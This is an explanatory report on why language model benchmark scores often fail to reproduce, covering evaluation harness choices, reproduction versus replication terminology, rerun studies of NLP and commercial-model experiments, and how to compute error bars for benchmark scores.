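# Reproducibility and Unjustified Capability Claims in Language Model Benchmarking

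## What a benchmark score is and what it means to reproduce one

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. MMLU, one of the most widely reported benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems. Developers announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and customers, researchers and regulators use them to judge what the models can do.

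Published scores often change when someone else runs the test. Even when a score is reproduced, readers often overestimate or underestimate what it shows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

### From a test item to a sentence in an abstract

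Developers usually train a model in several stages before anyone tests it. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the highly graded ones more likely. Much of this involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, so two training or test runs with different seeds can produce different results.

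Suppose a developer wants to test a new model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The developer would use an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model test questions, extracts its answers and scores them.

The harness wraps each question in a prompt, the full text that the model receives. There is no standard wording. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how several harnesses handle GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's script tells the model to give its final answer as one of the lettered options and sets no system message (a standing instruction that comes before the question). Another harness, openbench, tells the model to end with a line made up of the word "Answer" and a letter, and includes a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

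The model then computes its probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token at random according to them, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how varied the draws are, with lower values favouring the most likely tokens. OpenAI's script defaults to 1.0 and openbench to 0.5. Outputs still vary between runs at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

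Next the harness has to find the answer, which may come after several pages of reasoning. It usually searches for a fixed pattern, so a model that works out the right option but states it in a form the pattern misses gets no credit. Some harnesses instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and take the highest, without sampling an answer. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

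These choices can change a score by tens of percentage points. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining the popular harness lm-eval, reports results for GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% in the "cloze" set-up, where the harness shows the question alone and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. It scored 26.5%, about what blind guessing yields with four options, in the "MMLU-style" set-up, where the harness lists the options with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. On two related tests where the model also scored near chance, the paper traces the result to the model's failure to follow the format. The cloze set-up does not always produce the higher score. On the harder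 ARC-Challenge questions, another model, Mistral-7B, scored 50.1% with it and 72.4% with lettered options.

Multiple-choice items are easy to score once the harness has a letter. The model gets one point if the letter matches the key and none otherwise. Free-text answers are harder to score because many different sentences can express the same correct answer. The best automated tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test, which Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem". Evaluators work around it by restricting the possible answers, running a program that checks the result, using another model as judge or paying human graders, but each method has drawbacks.

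The score is then the average over all questions. If the model answers 143 of the 198 correctly, it scores 72%, and each question is worth about half a point. This figure is usually called pass@1, the share of items answered correctly in a single attempt, and it is often averaged over several runs. Pass@k instead counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it tends to be higher. On MMLU, the official script weights every question equally, but one can also weight every subject equally, which changes the result by several percentage points.

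A score of 72% means little alone, so the developer compares it with the score of a baseline, which is an existing model or method. Ideally the developer runs both through the same harness with the same care, but often the baseline's score comes straight from another developer's report. The developers of Llama, Meta's open model, had to copy figures for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla because neither model was available to run. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that model developers had used non-standard prompting for their MMLU scores, including Google's score for Gemini Ultra, which makes such comparisons unreliable. Hugging Face ran three implementations of MMLU on one set of models in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, and both the scores and the ranking of the models differed widely.

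The scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond, however, match those from independent runs, despite the differences between harnesses that Epoch AI lists.

In the last step, a person rather than software infers a capability claim from results on particular items. A capability claim is a statement about what a model can or cannot do, such as the abstract's claim that the new model outperforms its predecessor and shows strong scientific reasoning.

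### Four statements behind one number

Authors and readers easily confuse four claims that need different evidence: that this run scored 72%, that the model scores 72% on this benchmark, that the model is better than its rival, and that the model can reason.

The statement "This run scored 72%" describes what happened in one run. It is true if the harness worked as described and nobody miscopied the total. Anyone with the full logs can check it.

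Saying that a model scores 72% on a benchmark implies that someone else running it with another seed would also get close to 72%. For that to be true, the reported run has to be typical, and the claim has to include the settings, such as the prompt, the temperature and the company that serves the model. The International Network warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save money.

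To say that the model is better than its rival, one has to assume that the gap exceeds the chance variation in both scores and that both models were tested fairly. What counts as fair is open to dispute, because identical prompts keep the conditions equal but may suit one model and lower the other's score. An evaluator who wants to measure each model's best performance will have to prompt them differently. "Better" is also ambiguous. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the 198 questions are only one possible selection, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An author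 who claims that one model is better at this kind of question needs to compare their generalized accuracy.

The claim "the model can reason" depends on assumptions that rerunning the benchmark cannot test. The questions must require reasoning, not just recall or spotting a telltale pattern in the wording. The model must not have seen the questions or their answers in training, which is known as contamination. Success on multiple-choice science questions must also carry over to whatever else the reader understands by reasoning. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after, and audits of well-known benchmarks have found many problems with it. The International Network advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they run anything, partly because that definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

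The four statements do not each depend on the one before, though. There may well be other evidence that a model can reason, even if no rerun reproduces its 72%. The model may also beat its rival under every reasonable prompt, even if both models' exact scores vary. So a failed rerun weakens the statement it bears on, and how much it weakens the others depends on what else supports them.

### Reproduction and replication

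The natural way to check a published score is to obtain it again, but the terms for doing so conflict. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) sorts the literature into work that uses "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, work that calls a rerun with the same data and methods reproduction, and work that calls the same rerun replication. The second usage goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his students at Stanford to leave their theses in a state where a colleague could regenerate the figures with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for studies by independent investigators using new data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper swapped the two words with little justification, and others followed.

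The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, used the two terms in the swapped sense until 2020. It awards badges to papers whose results somebody else has confirmed, and that year it exchanged the badges' definitions to agree with other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team obtained the result with the authors' own artifacts (their code, data and so on), and "Results Replicated" means that a different team did so with artifacts it developed independently. ACM did not change the badges on earlier papers, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means on a paper from 2021.

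Measurement science means something else by reproducibility. In the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the field's standard dictionary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision under reproducibility conditions. It defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. For reproducibility, those conditions include different places, operators and measuring systems, and JCGM says a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not.

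On this view, reproducibility is a quantity, whereas ACM's badges record only a yes or a no. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies this idea to language processing and measures reproducibility with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If one laboratory gets 72% and another 68%, the mean is 70, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and the coefficient is about 4%. Whether 4% is good depends on the field. The paper cites typical values below 10% for enzyme assays and of 20 to 50% for tests on living cells, and notes that language processing has not yet established its own.

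Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, adopted the metrological sense and wrote of reproduction "under same conditions" and "under varied conditions". The field has not settled on this usage or any other, and *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) still finds different communities using the terms inconsistently. Commercial models complicate the terminology further because their owners update them. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, started from ACM's current definitions but then used the two terms interchangeably. Their work fitted neither definition, since the model had changed and the materials were incomplete.

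In this report, reproduction means repeating an experiment as nearly as possible under the original conditions, usually with the same code and data. Replication means testing the same finding again with new materials or under changed conditions. We choose the term based on what the researchers did, even if they used a different one. For example, rerunning a developer's harness on the same 198 questions is a reproduction, while writing 198 new questions of the same kind or deliberately changing the prompt is a replication. If the provider has updated the model since the original test, a rerun is an imperfect reproduction, and the best researchers can do is follow the metrologists' advice and state what changed.

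The distinction matters because a score can be reproducible and still be poor evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Belz and colleagues describe a team that successfully reproduced the results of six systems from a 2018 competition in understanding arguments. One score was exactly the same, the other five were within about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking did not change. The team then ran the systems on a corrected version of the test data, which removed unintended clues to the right answers, and the scores fell sharply. The original scores were real, but they were poor evidence that the systems understood arguments. Rerunning the original test could not fix this, because every rerun used the same flawed items.

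### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Concluding from those original scores that the systems understood arguments would be overclaiming, which means stating that a model or method can do more than the evidence shows. Underclaiming, which the researcher Samuel Bowman warned about in 2022, is stating or implying that models can do less than the evidence shows. In both cases, someone infers what a model can do from its score by relying on an assumption that the evidence does not support.

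GPT-NeoX's results on ARC-Easy show how easily the second can happen. A researcher who had only the 26.5% score might have reported that the model knows no school science. Biderman and colleagues write that if lettered options had been the standard format from the start, they might well have decided that their training text was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time looking for the wrong fault. The 72.4% score is good evidence that the model can pick out correct answers to such questions, but weak evidence that it understands science.

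A benchmark score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, settings and tools used to get a model to show what it can do. Too little elicitation hides abilities that the model has. Elicitation can also inflate the score, for example when an evaluator tries dozens of prompts on the same items used for the final result and reports the best score. The International Network calls this failure to keep tuning and test data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

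A single table can contain both errors. A developer who spends weeks tuning the new model's prompts but runs the baseline on default settings understates the old model's capability and therefore overstates the improvement. Commercial pressure mostly pushes developers to flatter their own models, which is a reason to expect more overstated capabilities than understated ones. But a claim that a model cannot do something needs as much evidence as a claim that it can, and a low score under one prompt is seldom enough.

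## What happened when published experiments were run again

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, were rerunning each other's experiments long before there were chatbots to test. Most of the evidence therefore concerns older, smaller systems, such as programs that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech.

### Reruns of older systems

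In their 2021 review, Belz and colleagues searched the main archive of NLP papers for titles containing "reproduc" or "replica" and added papers from elsewhere. They found 34 pairs of papers in which one tried to repeat the other under the same conditions, and they matched up 549 individual scores. In 36 cases the second team had no score to compare, for instance because the code did not work or the computing budget ran out. Of the remaining 513 pairs of scores, 77 were identical. The rerun score was worse in 258 and better in 178.

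Belz and colleagues also expressed the differences as percentages of the original scores. About three fifths of the differences exceeded 1% and about a quarter exceeded 5%. For an original score of 72, 1% is about 0.7 points and 5% is 3.6 points.

Later papers often quote the review's figure that 14.03% of scores came out exactly the same. The review gives this as a share of the 513 comparable pairs, but 77 of 513 is 15.0%. The 14.03% is 77 of 549, which counts the 36 attempts without a score as failures to match. Either denominator is defensible if it is stated. *From Guidelines to Practice* repeats the 14.03% and adds that reruns came out worse in 59.2% of cases, but that is the share among the 436 pairs that differed. The rerun was worse in 50.3% of all 513 comparable pairs.

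The reruns' tendency to score worse than the originals is more interesting than the low rate of exact matches, because random variation alone should produce better scores about as often as worse ones. Belz and colleagues had no clear explanation for it. One possible cause is that researchers try several settings or seeds and publish the best result, which tends to be partly luck that a rerun would not repeat. Another is that the paper left out some of the settings. The original team had tuned them, so a second team that has to guess one will usually get a lower score. The published score is inflated in the first case but accurate in the second. The counts are not enough to distinguish these causes. They are also weaker evidence than 436 independent experiments would be, because scores from the same paper tend to rise and fall together.

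The 34 pairs are also not a random sample, because a researcher who reruns an old system and gets the expected number has little reason to write a paper with "reproducibility" in the title.

Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, came closer to a random sample by starting from all 395 full papers at the 2011 and 2016 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's leading conference. Among the papers that used code, 19% from 2011 and 36% from 2016 had a working link to it. The team emailed the other authors to request their code. The emails mentioned that one sender was a past president of the association and gave the impression that someone was about to reproduce the recipient's study. The team still got the code for only 18% of the 2011 papers and 36% of the 2016 papers it asked about. In 17 cases, authors promised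 to send code but never did.

The team then picked five papers from each year among those whose code and data it had. It chose them at random, except for one whose authors had asked to take part. A master's student with an ordinary laptop spent up to eight working hours trying to reproduce each paper. She reproduced one exactly. Six of the ten succeeded if one allows deviations of up to two percentage points and sets aside one value she could not compute and some results from very small samples. She got no results for three of the 2011 papers. Another 2011 paper had reported a score of 94.98%. She got 94.8% with the software toolkit version used for the original paper and 83.3% with the newest version.

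Eight hours is a short time, so a failure within that limit is better evidence about the state of the code than about whether the finding is true. More time does not always help, though. Wieling and colleagues recall a 2013 study that reported two failed reproductions, even though one member of its team had written the original paper.

Belz and colleagues broke the student's work down into 120 score pairs: 60 identical, 12 better, 22 worse and 26 failed runs. Excluding the failed runs, 64% of her scores were identical to the originals, compared with 15% in the review as a whole. The two sets probably overlap, since the review summarises them in the same table. If all 120 pairs are among the review's 549, these ten papers account for 60 of its 77 exact matches, and the other studies matched exactly on only 17 of 419 scores. The rate evidently depends heavily on which studies are included,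 so neither 15% nor 64% is a usable estimate for the field.

Code has become easier to get since then. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, a different paper with the same main title, found that more papers at the major conferences were sharing code, especially where the conference promoted reproducibility. But in a 2024 survey of 149 NLP and machine learning researchers, reported by Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, obtaining code and other materials was still one of the two most common obstacles. The other was getting them to run. Of the 120 respondents who had tried to recreate someone else's work in the past five years, 42% said they always or frequently got broadly the same results. Of the 82 who had tried to recreate their own, 93% said so. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from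 what papers leave out, though people may also judge their own results more kindly, and the survey relied on their memory rather than on measurements.

### How close is close enough

"Broadly the same results" is vague, and a 2020 exercise called REPROLANG showed how much depends on how the phrase is interpreted. Branco, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *A Shared Task of a New, Collaborative Type to foster Reproducibility*, invited teams to reproduce papers from a list of 11. The organisers chose these from 20 candidates, 12 that authors had volunteered and 8 that the organisers had requested. All the authors agreed, and those who volunteered a paper had to explain why it was suitable. If anything, this selection should favour papers that reproduce well.

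Each team had to submit its software in a container, a package that includes everything a program needs to run. The organisers ran the software, then shortened the test data and ran the software again to see whether the output changed. Unchanged output could mean that the team had written the expected results into the code. Eleven submissions, covering seven of the papers, passed these checks.

Four of the eleven teams chose the same paper, in which Sowmya Vajjala and Taraka Rama described a program that sorts language learners' essays by proficiency level. All four found similarly large deviations from the published scores, but only Arhiliuc, Mitrović and Granitzer (2020), in *Language Proficiency Scoring*, concluded that the reproduction had failed. *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (2022) uses this case to argue that whether a rerun supports "the same conclusions"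 is a subjective judgement.

The organisers had left this decision to the teams. They gave their reviewers a five-point scale for how well the scores matched, but applying it took just as much judgement. A submission earned four points if the differences were "not essential" and three if they were notable but the results were still roughly aligned. The scale did not define either category in numbers.

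Vajjala reviewed the four submissions and wrote about them in *REPROLANG 2020 Language Proficiency Scoring Task* (2020). She and Rama had volunteered their paper because they thought it would be easy to reproduce, since the idea was simple and they had published the code, the data and their result files. Many of the rerun scores were close to theirs. But the conclusions changed in some set-ups because of apparently minor choices, such as how one team split the data for testing and which variant of a common accuracy measure it calculated. The program also did worse when teams tried it on other languages. Those tests were replications, so they are evidence about how widely the method works, not about whether the original numbers were right.

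*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction by Cohen and colleagues between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. Suppose a paper reports 72% for a new system and 65% for the baseline, and a rerun gives 69% and 62%. The rerun has reproduced the finding that the new system is seven points ahead, but neither of the values. It does not show whether the new system's design is what makes it better, a possible conclusion of the paper, because that depends on factors the rerun did not test.

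A report that an experiment "reproduced" is of little use unless it states what had to match and how closely. In Wieling and colleagues' study, the success rate was one in ten with zero tolerance and six in ten with a tolerance of two points. The right tolerance depends on the claim, since two points is too loose for a paper whose new system beat the old one by one point, but stricter than necessary for a paper that reported a gain of thirty.

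### Evaluations by human raters

NLP researchers often ask people to rate a system's output, because no automatic score captures whether a summary is informative or a paraphrase keeps the meaning. They also use these ratings to check the automatic scores, so unreliable ratings would undermine those too. In the British-funded ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries set out to learn what makes such evaluations reproducible. They planned to pick a balanced set of published experiments and have several laboratories repeat each one.

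Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* how the plan to repeat published human evaluations failed at the selection stage. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading venues that mentioned human evaluation and participants. Removing unsuitable papers, including those that would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat or that needed specialists such as doctors, left 116. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 of the 116 papers, and the type of rater was unclear in 37.

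The team wrote to all 116 corresponding authors and received replies for 39% of the papers, even after reminders. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had since left a graduate position and nobody had kept the files. Twenty authors sent enough information to continue. After several more rounds of questions, the team had complete information on 20 experiments from 15 of the 116 papers (13%).

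The project chose six of these experiments to repeat and, while preparing them, found errors, bugs or design flaws in five. Some were serious enough to make any conclusion from the original experiment unsafe. This is a stronger criticism than a failed rerun would have been, but it rests on six experiments, and Belz and colleagues describe the flaws anonymously to protect reputations. The project then changed its design to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run the new version. Comparing the two laboratories' results shows whether that kind of evaluation is repeatable, but is weaker evidence of whether the published result was right.

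The results came out through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise. In the 2025 round, laboratories carried out eight reruns of six published evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, measured agreement in several ways. One measure is CV\*, the coefficient of variation from the previous section, corrected for small samples. For human evaluations, they call a CV\* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. Another measure is whether the rerun put each pair of systems in the same order as the original.

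| What the raters judged | Mean CV\* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both reruns |
| Readability of questions and answers | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps the meaning | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one rerun, 0 of 1 in the other |
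| Factual errors in definitions | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The measures can give different results. In the readability study, the new raters scored every system about 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, but the order of the systems did not change. Readers could therefore rely on the original paper for which system was best, but not for whether that system deserved 4.7 or 3.9. The study of rewritten sentences fared worse, with one system falling from first place with 90 points out of 100 in the original to last place with 46 in the rerun.

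The study of definitions shows why a failed rerun does not prove the original wrong. Two raters checked scientific definitions written by three systems. In the original, they agreed on an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions, depending on the system. In the rerun, two other raters agreed on an error in 57%, 51% and 54%, which left little difference between the systems. The organisers then gave the same task to language models, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, putting the systems in the original order with a similar spread. Belz and colleagues think the original is probably closer to the truth and suggest that the two new raters may have been unusual. However, the language models may have agreed with each other because they share blind spots. Even so, with only two raters in each run, there was never much reason to trust the second pair over the first.

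Between 2023 and 2025 the series covered 26 evaluations, counting each quality that raters judged as a separate evaluation. Eight had a CV\* below 10, thirteen fell between 10 and 30, and five were above 30. Agreement tended to be better in evaluations that had more raters or offered only two or three possible answers. The two evaluations with the worst agreement had asked people to count things in a text, such as redundancies. The authors had all answered detailed questions and handed over their materials, so the typical published evaluation may well do worse.

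### Experiments on commercial models

Many recent studies send prompts to a model on a company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw it. Having the code and data is therefore no longer enough to repeat an experiment, as it was with older systems. Angermeir and colleagues examined how this affects research that uses language models for programming tasks. They took 78 articles from the 2024 ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, and added seven from another, the ASE, choosing only ones with a badge for their code and data. Of the 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete, working materials, but when the team tried to use them, only five sets were complete and working.

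Most of the problems were unrelated to language models. Of the 85 articles, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared materials too incomplete to use. Among the 18 that looked usable, the team found missing scripts, unspecified software versions and ordinary bugs. Eight of the 85 identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". To keep the test independent, the team did not ask the original authors for help, so some of the lost studies might have been recoverable. The 64 OpenAI studies that dropped out were not tested, so their exclusion does not show that their findings were wrong.

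The team ran each of the remaining five studies up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study. For four of them, 30 runs cost about $30 to $40. The team then estimated the range that would contain 95% of the rerun results and checked whether the published values fell inside it. No study reproduced in full. Two reproduced in part, meaning most of their published values were in range, and three did not reproduce.

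The largest gap was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. The paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of programs correctly from Python and 85.5% from Go. In 15 reruns, it translated 45.6% to 55.3% correctly from Python and 50.1% to 54.5% from Go. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it had used, and Angermeir and colleagues had to build the software environment themselves. Either might explain the gaps, as might an error in one of the two studies, and the reruns are not enough to determine the cause.

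A study that generated search patterns from plain-language descriptions failed less badly. Twenty-one of its 26 values fell outside the range, but the trends held. For example, results still improved when the model had ten attempts instead of one.

The two partial successes show a weakness in the test. In a study of whether GPT-3.5 can spot security flaws in code, about two thirds of the published values fell within the range of the reruns, but some of those ranges were very wide. With one prompt, precision (the share of the model's alarms that were correct) varied between 50% and 82% over the 30 runs, so the published 75.2% counts as reproduced, as would any other value in that range. In a study of a program that interprets system logs, 25 of 32 values were in range and the rest missed narrowly. One published value was 0.857 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it counts as a failure because the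 lowest rerun value was 0.862. The test is easier to pass when results vary more between runs, so a fair reading also has to consider the size of the gap, and by that measure the log study reproduced very well.

The fifth study reported that a model summarises code better when the prompt includes extra facts that software extracts from the code than with a baseline prompt that only shows similar examples. Most of the experiments used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn, so Angermeir and colleagues could rerun only the part that used GPT-3.5, on what may have been a newer version. The extra facts still helped slightly for Java, but for Python and PHP the enriched prompt did worse than the baseline. For Java and Python, the baseline also scored higher than the original paper had reported. The original finding may well have been correct for the model of the time, but a reader who took it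 as general advice on prompting would have been misled within about a year.

Angermeir and colleagues discuss their results alongside earlier warnings, including *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) by Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff. They also cite that paper for the effect of prompting style on how much a model's outputs vary.

### Badges and disappearing models

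Conferences also award ACM's "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge, which certifies that reviewers found a paper's code and data complete, working and well documented. About a year after the award, Angermeir and colleagues checked the articles that held it. (They give the number as 16, though their counts for the two conferences add up to 15.) Four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not run and one lacked adequate instructions, so about half did not meet the badge's requirements. Most of the materials had not changed since 2024, so it is unlikely that the authors had removed anything. Reviewers may have been too generous, or the software that the code depends on may have changed.

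In a larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) inspected 640 papers and their materials without rerunning the experiments. Among the papers from 2025, code was missing, incomplete or not runnable for 21% of the 34 with a badge and 34% of the 135 without one. But half of the badged papers did not specify the versions of their data, models or software, compared with 39% of the rest. If these figures are typical, a badge makes it more likely that the code is available and works, but not that it will still give the same results later.

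Versions matter more when a company controls the model. A general name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently offers, so two researchers who use the same name a few months apart may be testing different models without knowing it. OpenAI also offers dated versions, which it promises not to change in ways that affect the output. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise but could not, because too few studies had specified a dated version. Of the 18 sets of materials that had looked usable, ten did not specify one.

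Dated model versions also become unavailable eventually. At least four of those 18 studies depended on models that OpenAI had already withdrawn, the only obstacle the team met that was specific to commercial models. Nobody outside the company can now rerun those experiments, however carefully they were documented. Other researchers can still test the finding on another model, but a different result would not make the original score any more or less certain.

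Angermeir and colleagues rejected the idea that, because models keep improving, old scores at least show the minimum that newer models can do. Reruns of the translation and summarisation studies gave some scores well below the published ones, so one cannot assume that a provider's update improves a model on a particular task. This evidence comes from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it does not show that much stronger successors would also fall short.

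Anyone who keeps a copy of a model with downloadable parameters can still run it years later, even if the developer withdraws it. About half of the 85 articles included no comparison with such a model. Authors also rarely warn readers that a model may be withdrawn. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which classifies the limitations that NLP researchers admit to in their own papers, found that they acknowledged a reproducibility gap of any kind in only 181 papers, or 1.1%. In one of these, the researchers noted that their GPT-4 results might be hard to reproduce if the service changed.

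## How large a difference in scores must be to mean anything

Two equally good models will seldom get the same score on a benchmark. How large a gap has to be before it counts as evidence of a real difference depends mainly on the number of test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies long-established statistical methods to language model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a huge, imaginary pool of similar items, so the benchmark score is an estimate of the score on the whole pool. NIST calls the score on the whole pool generalized accuracy.

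### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of the pool correctly. Its score on a randomly drawn item is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from p. That distance is 1 − p for a correct answer and p for a wrong one, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws of n items.

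For a model that scores 30% on 30 items, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. An average of many independent items roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore 30% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 14% to 46%. If evaluators drew many sets of items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value.

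A score of 72% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 78%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many questions.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few items, especially near 0% or 100%, where scores can't spread equally in both directions. The formula also needs the true p, but evaluators have only the observed score to use instead. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail.

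Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve. They simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, in which they knew the model's true accuracy, and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws items from the observed results, also contained the true accuracy too rarely on small benchmarks.

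Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy compatible with the observed score when the standard error is calculated from that accuracy. The Bayesian interval comes from treating all accuracies as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. Each takes a line or two of code.

| Correct answers out of 30 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
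|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 9 | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

For a score of 9 out of 30, the better formula moves the interval by only two or three points, and both versions are more than 30 points wide, so the small number of items is a much bigger problem than the choice of formula. The formula matters a great deal when scores are near 0 or 100%. A model that solves none of 30 problems might still solve one in ten of the wider pool, so "the model cannot do this" would be underclaiming.

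### More runs or more items

A score varies for two reasons. The model may answer the same item differently each time, and a different set of items would have been easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. If V<sub>items</sub> is the variance of the model's success rate from item to item, V<sub>answers</sub> is the average variance of its answers to a single item, and the evaluator runs each of n items K times, the variance of the average score is

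(V<sub>items</sub> + V<sub>answers</sub>/K) / n.

More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, which makes V<sub>items</sub> 1/12 and V<sub>answers</sub> 1/6. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Items | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
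|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 198 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Ten runs give most of the benefit available from repetition. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least ten for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems worth 3.3 points each. That is good advice for steadying the score on those 30 problems, but more runs barely reduce the uncertainty about scores on other competition problems. An evaluator who treated the 300 answers from ten runs as answers to 300 different problems would get a standard error of 2.9 points, half the correct figure.

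Scores vary between repeated runs of the same question and from one question to another, and the balance between the two differs from test to test. NIST analysed the results of 22 models and found that a group of them averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in scores less for the table problems than for the logic ones.

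The uncertainty an error bar should include depends on the claim. If the claim is only about performance on these exact items, the ordinary formula gives too wide an interval, because it includes the variation from sampling the items. An interval based only on variation between runs is too narrow for a claim about the wider pool the items came from. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's developers for publishing intervals of this second kind for their set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. Those intervals would be fine for the very few readers who care about only those tasks.

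NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of every item and the ability of every system together. These models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they rely on more assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework with a similar layered structure.

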